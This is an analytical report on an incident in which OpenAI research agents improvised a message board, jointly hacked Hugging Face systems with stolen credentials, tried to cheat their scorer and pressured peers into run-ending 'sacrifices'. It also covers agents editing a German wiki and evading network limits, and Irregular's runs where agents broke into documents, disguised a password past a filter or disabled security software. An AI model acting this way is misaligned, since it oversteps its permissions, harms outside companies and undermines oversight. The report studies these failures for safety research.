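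More worryingly, some agents treated the board's rules as the only limits on what they were allowed to do. After gaining access to a cloud service's credentials, one noted that there were no holds and that the board's rules did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. A hold was only a request from another agent to leave something alone, so the lack of one did not indicate whether the credentials' owner would object.

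### Names and signatures

For most of the incident, nothing prevented one agent from posting under another's name. At about 07:00 on July 13, an agent reported that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Another agent raised the concern that someone might do this on purpose.

The agents responded with digital signatures. An agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

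At 07:33 CDA23, one of the leading coordinators among the agents that day, published a key and announced that future orders to go ahead would need a signature. A second agent published its own key 12 minutes later, and at least 19 had done so by 09:51. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. Three of the 19 signed only one message.

Signing caught on much faster than mailboxes, which took about 13 hours to go from the first attempt to the first clear case of copying. CDA23's announcement probably helped, because it gave agents a reason to sign orders they wanted others to act on. The recent mix-up had also made the danger obvious. The practice outlasted the group that started it, as agents that rediscovered the board after July 13 took up signing too.

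However carefully agents checked a signature, it showed only that a message came from whoever had published the key. Any agent could publish a key under any name, and a valid signature did not give the signer the right to issue orders. Once other agents knew an agent's key, though, signing prevented an impostor or a confused agent from sending messages as that agent.

Even this protection depended on agents checking the signatures. One agent verified CDA23's first signed message and two that followed, then told the others. Another saw that a script appeared to come from an agent called FreshX, considered verifying the signature, but ran the script without doing so. It then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. The investigators don't say that the signature was false, but nobody reading the agent's report could have known that it hadn't checked.

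### Duplicated work, false alarms and wrong theories

Copies also wasted effort because they tended to act alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents that came online together had to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository. The Hugging Face agents also duplicated work, setting up two boards and inventing the mailbox twice. Dividing the work only helps if agents learn what others are doing before they start, and many probably didn't because they had tens of thousands of messages to search.

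The agents also spread mistakes through the board. Several of the early scripts meant to detect the scorer went off when the agents that set them touched their own flags. These agents had to apologise and explain that the scorer had not run. Wijk and colleagues found 351 messages that looked like reports from such scripts, but expect most to be false positives, partly because a report triggered by accident looks the same as a real one.

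The agents were confused longest about resets, which returned an agent's sandbox to an earlier state. They wanted to predict resets because they hoped one would also reload a target program, perhaps with an easier version. They first thought that a shortage of memory caused the resets, but this theory lost support when other agents reported resets while using very little memory.

On the evening of July 9, an agent took a recent wave of resets as proof that the resets were periodic. It predicted the next wave for 20:20 and told the team responsible for the replacement programs to get ready. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly said so. Two larger waves around the night of July 10 surprised everyone. Another agent used the gap between them to predict a third and persuaded several agents to bring their plans forward, but no wave came at the predicted time.

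An agent built a reliable way to study the problem only after these failures. Its program posted regular messages to the board, so the time they stopped would show when a reset had happened. They stopped early on July 12, and the group seems to have learned one minor detail about how resets worked.

The memory theory was easy to correct because many agents could compare it with their own experience. They could not check a forecast of the next wave until the predicted time had passed, and by then some had already acted on it. The agents were also copies of very few models, so reasoning that convinced one was likely to convince others, which made a second opinion from another copy a less useful check than one from an independent colleague.

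### How much of an organisation was it?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the group as a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. This is partly true. The successor ran several projects at once and delegated them through other agents, and the work reached perhaps a third of the group. Wijk and colleagues credit it with orchestrating a significant fraction of the research into cheating.

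But about 90 per cent of assignments came from other agents, even while the successor was active. The successor could not dismiss other agents, cut their budgets or stop them from taking orders from someone else. It had also lost its leading position by the height of the attack on Hugging Face. Its assignments were more like well-informed requests, which other agents usually had their own reasons to accept.

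The investigators sorted roughly 70,000 messages from July 7 to 13, mainly by their opening words. About 53 per cent shared information or ideas, 27 per cent were questions or requests, and only about 5 per cent were for coordination, such as holds, vetoes, plans and claims to a task. This understates the amount of coordination, since at least one of the successor's own assignments began as a reply and so would have been counted as information. Even so, the agents evidently used the board much more to exchange knowledge than to direct one another.

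The agents wrote constantly of teams, owners, deadlines and phases, but these words alone don't show that they were organised, since an agent can call itself the owner of a project without the others taking notice. They may have been only imitating an organisation. Much of the vocabulary could have come from human writing about projects, and their training may also have contributed, because OpenAI let models delegate work to other agents in some of it.

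In several cases, however, the language of organisation changed what agents did. One agent gave up a plan because of a veto, D hesitated over a file because it belonged to B, and agents spent hours on work that a stranger had assigned to them. The agents also found new coordinators on July 13, after all eleven of the attack's main ones had stopped running, which they would not have needed to do if they had only been using the language of organisation.

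The rules seem to have worked best among a few agents that were already dealing with one another. D and B were on the same team, and the first successful mailbox began with two agents that probably shared a task. Holds meant for everyone worked less well. The cases are few, but the pattern makes sense because members of a small team could expect a reply and notice when someone broke a rule, while agents on the wider board had little way of holding one another to account. Anthropic sees this as a general problem, since today's agents have no reputation to lose and no court to settle their disputes.

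If this is right, the group was a loose collection of small teams that shared one noticeboard, with a few busy coordinators connecting them. How well the teams usually functioned is unknown. The investigators had AI agents search every transcript for team structures but had little time to read the results, and they don't report how many holds and vetoes agents in the group respected.

It is also unclear whether a proper hierarchy would have helped the agents. In Anthropic's experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game. Some groups were told only to form teams, others were given a list of roles, and others had one agent named as chief executive. The structure hardly mattered, and all the games were bad. How the agents handled shared work depended more on the model. Agents using two older models made many conflicting changes that never became part of the finished code,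 while those using two newer models avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files widely and still got most of their changes accepted.

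## Why did agents join the attack and take losses for the group?

No agent on the message board could punish another for ignoring a request. Yet over 90 per cent of the agents that had been there for at least four hours joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some ran experiments that could have ended their chance of passing. Their private reasoning shows what they hoped to gain much more clearly than why they were so ready to help. That readiness probably depends on training that the investigators could not examine.

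### The motives agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on July 11, and tag every motive they found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
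| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The categories overlap heavily. Agents received between three and four tags on average, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had the two most common tags. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

An agent looking for a way to fool the scorer might have been working for itself, for the group or for both, since finding one would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The figure of 21 for helping peers depends on agents having stated that motive, so it is probably too low.

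Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One agent, later the first to run commands on a Hugging Face server, knew that another agent had already searched one dataset and found nothing. It thought hidden logs might still contain new ideas, and that with its large budget it could "help broader ecosystem". Others picked a project almost as soon as they found the board, without working out whether it would help with their own task.

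### Experiments that could end a run

Agents took a risk when they left scripts that reported on the scorer, because a faulty script might disrupt the grading and make the agent that left it fail. One agent noted that it would not be around to see the evidence, but left a script anyway because it thought this would be altruistic.

Other agents volunteered to take down their own target programs, hoping that an easier version would replace them. If this didn't work, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. One volunteer was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it chose to go ahead.

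Agents that ran risky experiments for the group could end their own runs. On July 9, one agent urged another, which had little budget left, to try forcing a reset, and promised that others would watch the board for the result. The volunteer said it would report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it, and the group became more careful about forcing resets. Testing ways to falsify records also seems to have ended several runs.

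Recruiters, the long-running agents assigned to find volunteers, sometimes pressed hard. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take down its target, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had no chance of a passing score, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor" its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" were reasons to go ahead. It seems to have agreed. The investigators pieced the recruiter's message together from two parts and did not confirm that the experiment took place.

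Another recruit still had a very large budget. It worried that ending its run would help the team but forfeit its own chance. Other agents told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it gave in after reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The investigators could not determine what happened next.

The last two recruits and the "permadeath" volunteer all believed they were poisoned and could no longer pass, so they expected to lose little. They were wrong about the scorer, but their motives have to be judged by the loss they expected, and "sacrifice" overstates that loss.

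The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts behaved differently when it had something to lose. It was over 90 per cent confident in the flag it had calculated and expected it to pass. It had also prepared a more ambitious script of its own, but estimated that the script would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling its task. It deleted the script minutes before submitting its answer.

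### Self-interest and its limits

The simplest explanation is that agents with the same obstacle shared an interest in removing it. This explains why nearly all agents were interested in the scorer and why most agents on the board had impossible tasks. It also fits the agent that deleted its script when the risk to itself looked too high.

Self-interest explains less well why some agents helped others just before their own runs ended. Having nothing left to lose removes an agent's selfish reason to refuse a dangerous experiment, but it doesn't give the agent a selfish reason to agree, and the others could not repay it afterwards.

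Wijk and colleagues did not observe agents free-riding by working on their own tasks while others did the research that everyone needed, although self-interested agents should also have been tempted to do this. Agents preferred work that might help with their own tasks, and a small fraction stuck to those, but most shared discoveries freely. Some built tools for other agents' tasks, in one case partly out of intellectual interest.

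### Habits from training

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages that led other agents away from their goals. Its report gives the most detail on how training could have encouraged the first agents to keep looking for workarounds.

In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator access and changed the time. It received a positive reward for this. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased as training went on. Cheating also increased over the runs that contributed to the incident.

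The research model's persistence made this worse. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. An agent trained this way might well keep trying after concluding that the task was impossible, as many agents on the board did.

However, OpenAI's evidence comes from looking back over old runs. A model usually becomes more capable during training, so it may probe more just because it has become better at finding openings. To show that the rewards caused the increase, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards.

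These habits also explain the attack better than they explain the sacrifices. If a model is rewarded only for passing its own task, training should discourage it from risking that task for another agent, so something else must have made the agents willing to do so.

The best candidate explanation is that the agents were trained to collaborate. A subagent launched through OpenAI's official tool does useful work by helping with another agent's task. If this behaviour carried over to the message board, the research model's agents may have treated strangers as teammates. That would explain why they shared freely, and perhaps why they took losses for the group.

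There is little evidence for this. OpenAI does not say how it divided rewards among the agents when training them with the tool. An agent could have learned to accept a loss of its own if all the agents were rewarded for the team's result, but this is much less likely if each was rewarded separately. In OpenAI's example of an improvised message, an agent posts the answer to one question while asking for the answer to another, which looks more like a trade than a sacrifice.

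OpenAI trains its frontier models in general to use the collaboration tool, so that training probably influenced GPT-5.6 Sol too. Sol's possibly greater reluctance to attack therefore does not settle the matter.

### Orders and examples

Agents may also have mistaken messages from their peers for instructions they had to follow. Language models are trained to carry out requests, and an assignment on the board could look much like a user's request. When KAM1196A first agreed to its experiment, it reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." OpenAI now plans to train agents to better resist messages from unverified channels.

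But obedience can explain only part of what happened. Three quarters of the agents in the busiest hour had no tag for an assignment or division of labour, and agents often delayed or ignored what others asked. The recruiters' arguments also suggest that an order alone was not always enough. KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to others, which it would not have needed to do if it had considered the request binding.

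Seeing others take part may have influenced the agents. One admitted that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." With hundreds of agents already attacking, an agent might have concluded that the attack was acceptable, or at least that its own contribution made little difference.

The rush to join on July 11 is weaker evidence than it looks that agents joined because many others had. The attack also became more promising as more agents joined, because others had posted a working method and credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. This would have given agents a new reason to take part even if they ignored how many others had joined.

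The most plausible explanation combines several of these. The shared obstacle gave the agents a common goal, and their training made them unlikely to give up on it. Collaboration training probably made them more willing to take losses, and recruiters used that willingness by telling agents they had nothing left to lose. The example of other agents may also have influenced them, but it is unclear how much.

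### Hesitation and refusal

The agents generally knew they were doing something they had not been asked to do. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found strong evidence that agents often acknowledged it in their reasoning. The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

This knowledge rarely stopped them. The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, decided that this was malicious, and kept away. Some of the others that stayed out may have had similar scruples, or they may have been busy with something else.

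A second agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, and as far as the investigators know, it never did. But it kept investigating with stolen credentials.

The veto on emailing a dataset's owner was similarly limited. The agent that proposed the email had already wondered whether it was appropriate, but the agent that objected advised getting the data directly through Hugging Face instead. The veto spared the researcher an unwanted email but did not protect the company.

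In the last two cases, agents refused a particular act but carried on with the wider attack. Perhaps deleting a company's machines and approaching a real person were easier to recognise as wrong than reading files with someone else's password. Two cases are too few to show a general pattern.

The agents may have shown little restraint partly because of their instructions. The rule against using other routes came with a warning about failing, so an agent could read it as a condition for passing and look for a way around it. The system prompts in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

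After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the model ran with Codex's system prompt and surrounding software. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. However, OpenAI does not say which model it tested or whether the agents could see messages from others. It also changed the prompt and the software together, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

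### Why no agent alerted a human

Agents almost never considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about reporting it and found between three and six genuine examples, but none of these agents made a report.

One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task. Another recognised that it was looking at a massive real security breach, asked itself whether it could notify anyone, and answered "No user." It decided only not to use the secrets it had found. A third was confident that others were using outside data without permission, but concluded that it had no way to report this externally.

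It is unclear whether OpenAI had given the agents a way to contact its staff. If it had not, the setup is partly to blame. But the agents didn't look for a way, though some had found routes to the open internet. Reporting would not have improved an agent's score, and it might have ended the whole effort.

Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One saw a private key in a set of logs and asked the group for urgent containment, although another agent in that group had presumably exposed the key.

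### Telling the explanations apart

Experiments could separate these explanations better than reading more of the transcripts. For example, an experiment could give agents solvable tasks and then show them a request for help from a stranger whose task is impossible. Agents acting only in their own interest should ignore the request, especially if helping would put their own task at risk, while agents that had learned to treat every other agent as a teammate should often help.

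Another experiment would give an agent an impossible task, a large budget and a simulated version of Hugging Face to attack, but no sign that other agents existed. If it attacked as readily as the agents in July, its decision could be explained without orders or the example of other agents. Researchers could then add messages that phrased the same information as an order, a request or a plain report, with or without the news that hundreds of agents had already joined.

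Researchers could test the role of training with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If copies from before the model learned to use improvised channels refused to make sacrifices and later copies agreed, this would suggest that training was the cause. The later copies would also be more capable, so a cleaner comparison would use two models that differed only in whether they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI has moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, so it would have to run the test itself or give others access.

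Researchers with access to the model could run an easier test using the transcripts. They could restart the model from the point just before KAM1196A agreed to its experiment, leave out the recruiter's appeal and see how often it still agreed. They could then restore the appeal and remove the agent's belief that it was poisoned. If the agent usually refused once it thought it could still pass, the sacrifice would have depended mainly on having little to lose.

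## Where else has undesigned coordination been observed or tested?

OpenAI's agents improvised another channel in 2026 besides the message board in the package store. In May and June, agents working on web research exchanged answers through a German wiki. Experimenters have also seen language models agree on common words, settle into complementary roles and persuade one another to break rules. In most of these experiments, though, people had supplied the roles, the channel or a reward for agreeing, so the results are weaker evidence of what agents do when nobody invites them to coordinate.

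### Answers on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four outside researchers published in September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity took place on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers with only 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits. Each task was a series of questions, usually five. In one example, the agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then very short periods for the rest. They could search and experiment during the break, but they didn't know the next questions. An agent that had already seen those questions could greatly help the others by posting the answers.

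The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but a flaw in the wiki's old software let them edit its pages. From May 24 they posted lists of links useful for their tasks, and on June 16 they began to address one another directly. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Willison (2026) reports about 13,000 edits over the following week. The technology site TechSpot reports 14,666 edits from May 11 to July 2, under 3,103 agent names, so nearly nine-tenths of the edits came in the week after June 16.

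Two episodes are hard to explain as copies of a model acting alike. On June 19, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. A notice on the wiki listed the address of such a copy in case the original vanished. The next day, an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent, which had apparently learned the method from the first, claimed to have used it successfully.

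A similar prefix is not enough to show that two groups were in contact. The ZZZ prefix on the wiki resembles the "zz" prefix on the Hugging Face message board, but the researchers think the groups were probably separate. The agents on the wiki wanted to delay deletion, while the message board prefix put messages at the top of a list.

It is less clear how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, so later agents already knew where to look. Agents may also have found the site by reasoning. The researchers asked Kimi K3, another company's model, what kinds of software might let a reader write, and its answers included early wikis. When they asked for examples, the type of software behind DSE wiki came second among the wikis it named. Copies of one model could therefore have independently narrowed their search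 to the same few sites, where later agents might have found earlier agents' posts.

The researchers had no comparison condition and could see only the agents' posts, not their instructions or private reasoning. They are unsure whether the task was part of training or testing. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2, and the researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. OpenAI may simply have ended the run. If it instead blocked the wiki and let the agents continue with the same task, the change in their results would show how much the wiki had helped them.

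*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. One member had his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. The count suggests that the activity was widespread, but a single group of agents could have visited several of the sites. Searching for familiar phrases will also miss agents that wrote differently.

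The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. This total is weak evidence of coordination because the incidents include faked results and sandbox escapes, which an agent can manage alone.

### Designed roles, undesigned attacks

In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), the experimenters supplied the channel and the roles, and only the decision to hack came from the agents. Irregular, a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, set up a network for a fictional firm and gave agents built on public models routine office work. It did not mention security in the instructions, but it stressed that the work was important and urged agents to keep going when something went wrong.

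In one scenario, a manager agent passed research requests to an analyst agent. A user asked when the chief executive would step down, and the answer was only in a restricted document. The analyst reported that it had been denied access. The manager, whose instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", demanded another attempt and eventually ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the document system, broke in and returned the answer.

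Another scenario paired an author agent with a reviewer agent to write social media posts. A malicious user asked for a post containing an administrator's password and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs, but in some the author persuaded the reviewer that the decision was not theirs to make. A filter then blocked the post, and in a few runs the two agents tried disguising the password in different ways until one got through.

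Irregular identifies four factors that seem to contribute:

- tools with few limits, such as a command line
- instructions that encourage initiative, which Irregular says give agents a "sense of agency"
- obstacles and hints in the environment, such as an "access denied" message
- feedback loops, in which one agent cannot finish and the other will not let it stop

Only the last of these needs a second agent, and a third scenario suggests it isn't essential. In that scenario, a lone agent running a backup server was asked to download a file that turned out to be malware. It often refused once the security software blocked the file, but in at least one run it found an administrator's password and switched the software off.

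Irregular reports no results for a single agent with both the manager's instructions and the analyst's tools, or for the pair without the line about not taking no for an answer. Both comparisons are needed to measure what the second agent adds. Irregular also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so it's unclear how often "sometimes" is.

The transcripts are still useful because they show agents refusing, receiving a message from another agent and then giving in. Recruiters on the Hugging Face message board pressed volunteers in a similar way. The messages in the transcripts may not be why the agents gave in, since a model that refuses once may comply on a second attempt by chance. Pressure could also produce deadlock. The author agent was told not to stop until the post was published, so when the reviewer held firm, the two kept arguing.

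### Measuring coordination without messages

Coordination is harder to recognise when agents exchange no messages. In Riedl's guessing game, for example, ten agents had to make their numbers add up to a hidden target without messaging each other. Riedl measures coordination using synergy, the information that two agents' behaviour provides together but neither agent's behaviour provides alone.

Suppose agents A and B have each just guessed high or low, with equal chances, and an observer wants to predict A's next guess. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers.

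| How A chooses its next guess | From A's last guess | From B's last guess | From both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own last guess | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| Repeats its last guess, which always matches B's | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Guesses high only if the last two guesses differed | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the last row, learning that A guessed high still leaves its next guess at fifty-fifty, and so does learning what B guessed. Knowing both settles it. In general, the information that two agents provide is the sum of four parts:

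total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Riedl calculates this synergy for every pair of agents in a group, using the pair's current guesses to predict both agents' next guesses, and takes the median.

Agents can get a positive score without coordinating. Suppose A and B ignore each other, and each usually repeats its own last guess. The two guesses then provide equal amounts of information about the pair's next state, though one is about A and the other about B. The formula Riedl uses compares only the amounts, so it counts them as the same information and reports redundancy that isn't there. Because the parts must add up to the total, it also reports an equal amount of false synergy.

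Riedl guards against false positives by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle shifts the agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the match between its guesses and everyone else's. Two agents that only followed their own habits would score about the same on the shifted and real records. A higher score on the real records suggests that the agents' choices depended on one another, which in this game could happen only through the shared feedback.

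Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also asked agents to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above the baseline under all three. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict how far the group would be from its target in the next round, but only under the third set of instructions.

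Yet the groups given the third set of instructions did not find the target significantly more often than the others. Riedl found that groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, which makes sense if agents need a common aim as well as different roles, but neither predicted success on its own. The third set of instructions may have helped by raising synergy, but the estimate of that effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

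The statistical evidence is also stronger for the groups as a whole than for any one of them. A second test measured whether a group's total error was more predictable than its members' separate guesses could explain. About 3.5 per cent of groups passed the 5 per cent significance threshold, fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, so either a few groups showed a very strong effect or many showed a weak one in the same direction. An investigator with records from a single group would learn little from this test.

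Many groups failed to coordinate. In 7,150 preliminary games, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so a group of 15 had about 37 per cent of the odds of a group of three. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, but some of its agents got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that depended on everyone else's guesses.

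All of this evidence comes from one artificial task. Although Riedl did not design the agents' roles, the setup encouraged coordination. The agents knew that they were playing a group game, and Riedl had asked the best-coordinated ones to consider the others.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes that collective behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This would exclude some cases that researchers usually call emergent. For example, once every agent in a population always uses the same word, each agent's next choice is certain and there is nothing left to predict. The population would then have no synergy, even if nobody had told the agents which word to use.

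### Agreeing on a word

The naming game, a standard experiment on conventions, rewards agents for making the same choice, whereas Riedl's game rewards them for making different ones. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with populations of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their own last five interactions, but their instructions described a game with one partner and did not mention a population.

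With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran a mathematical version of the game in which agents follow a few simple rules. It produced much the same pattern, so forming a convention doesn't seem to require sophisticated reasoning.

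The populations also developed preferences that the individual agents did not have at first. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction this had risen to about 56 per cent, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one sequence of two failed matches it chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. As agents matched on M more often, more of them remembered it as successful. Testing a single agent's first choices would not have revealed this bias.

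Conventions could also be fragile. Flint Ashery and colleagues planted agents that always used the rival letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25 per cent in a laboratory study of people. The 2 per cent was a single agent in a population of 48. Its agents remembered only three interactions, which may have made them easier to sway. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any planted agents.

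*Indirect tipping* (2026) treats such planted agents as a possible means of attack. In the original experiment, any two agents could meet, which is rarely true in a real network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varies which agents can interact. It replaces live models with choice rules extracted from four of them, lets each population play for up to 100,000 rounds, and records which populations never agree.

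In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may only be repeating their training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. If a model can already predict from its training data how such experiments turn out, the result may not be spontaneous. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes repeating it trivial.

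In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked believed it was playing against a single opponent. An agent following the strategy the models described would have kept using its first successful letter, so different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would not have agreed on one. A few planted agents also could not have overturned the result if the models were following a memorised script.

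This convincingly explains how whole populations came to agree, but it doesn't show that the habit of repeating a successful choice is new. That habit may well come from training data. Its origin matters to researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for people. It matters less for security, because agents that learned about conventions from training data still form them.

### Collusion as a choice

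Unlike agreeing on a letter, the cooperation that Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) study in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* would be harmful. Their agents act as sellers in a simulated market and can choose to collude in secret.

Letting agents choose whether to collude is a better test of undesigned coordination than telling them to collude, as Rose and colleagues did. But a seller has an obvious reason to want higher prices, and price-fixing is familiar from the human writing that models learn from. Agents with separate technical tasks have to discover a common interest before they can act on it, so results from markets may not apply to them.

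*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, deals with steganography, or hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. Two agents could use it to share information without their operator noticing. Asking a model to hide a message tests whether it can, but gives little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

The Hugging Face agents wrote mostly in readable English, but in rare cases the agents in Irregular's experiment hid the password inside an innocent-looking post after a filter had blocked the plain version. Perhaps agents conceal information mainly when something prevents them from sharing it openly.

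### Teams that learned through training

Undesigned teamwork predates language-model agents. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders as a team for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The agents had no language for making plans. Over millions of games, the hiders learned to shut themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

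Nobody had programmed these strategies, though the shared reward gave every agent a reason to help its teammates. The agents learned them slowly, as training adjusted their networks over many games. In the naming game, by contrast, agents reached agreement within a few rounds without any change to the models, because each agent could see a record of its recent results.

If Willison is right that training taught the agents on the German wiki where to meet, they may have relied on both kinds of learning, with the posts supplying only the answers and workarounds. Deleting the posts would then remove what the agents had learned from one another during the run, but training would still lead new copies of the model to the same wiki.

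## Which theories explain coordination that nobody designed?

Nobody organised the agents on the German wiki or the Hugging Face message board. Decades before language models existed, zoologists, economists, philosophers and sociologists developed theories of coordination that nobody designed. Five of these theories help explain the agents' behaviour, though each explains some parts of it much better than others.

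### Stigmergy

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea of stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites build. Stigmergy is coordination through traces that are left in a shared environment and prompt others to act. According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Grassé wanted to understand why a colony looks well organised even though each insect seems to follow its own agenda and pay little attention to its nestmates. Some researchers had treated the colony as a single organism with laws of its own. Others had argued that the insects only worked side by side and that observers imagined the cooperation.

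Grassé proposed that the half-built nest guides the builders. Termites drop pellets of soil soaked in pheromone, a chemical that attracts other termites. They drop them at random at first, but once a pile happens to reach a critical size, its scent draws more termites, which add more pellets and strengthen the scent, and a pillar goes up. If there are too few termites, the pheromone evaporates before the next one passes and no pillar forms. The theory therefore predicts that coordination will appear quite suddenly once enough individuals use the same space.

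Stigmergy fits the origin of the message boards well. OpenAI's agents sometimes left notes in a shared system to aid their own memory, and other agents found them. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a similar possibility in solitary wasps. A wasp that cannot tell its own work from another's can continue the other's nest, so two wasps could build one nest without any social instinct. They add that a lasting social life takes more than stigmergy, because the animals must also gather densely in one place and stay together long enough to benefit. The agents could gather in the package store, and they had time to do so because their runs were long.

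The growth of the main board is harder to explain this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, but the next three hours added only 765 messages and 23 new agents. If messages had simply attracted more messages, growth should have sped up. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further sets of them on July 10 and 11. Perhaps most of the agents exploring that part of the store had joined early, and further growth depended on new ones arriving.

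The agents also asked one another questions, replied and bargained, whereas a termite responds to a pellet regardless of which termite dropped it. The investigators counted 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, about 39 per cent of all text messages.

Whether this counts against the theory depends on how broadly we define stigmergy. According to Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, Grassé meant stimulation by work, but researchers now usually include any change an animal makes to its environment. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* extends the idea to Wikipedia, where one edit prompts the next. Under a definition this broad, every message on a board is a trace. The theory then fits any group that communicates in writing, so it predicts very little. The narrower definition is more useful. It covers an agent that picks up a half-finished script or notices which packages others have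 fetched, but not a negotiation over who will run an experiment.

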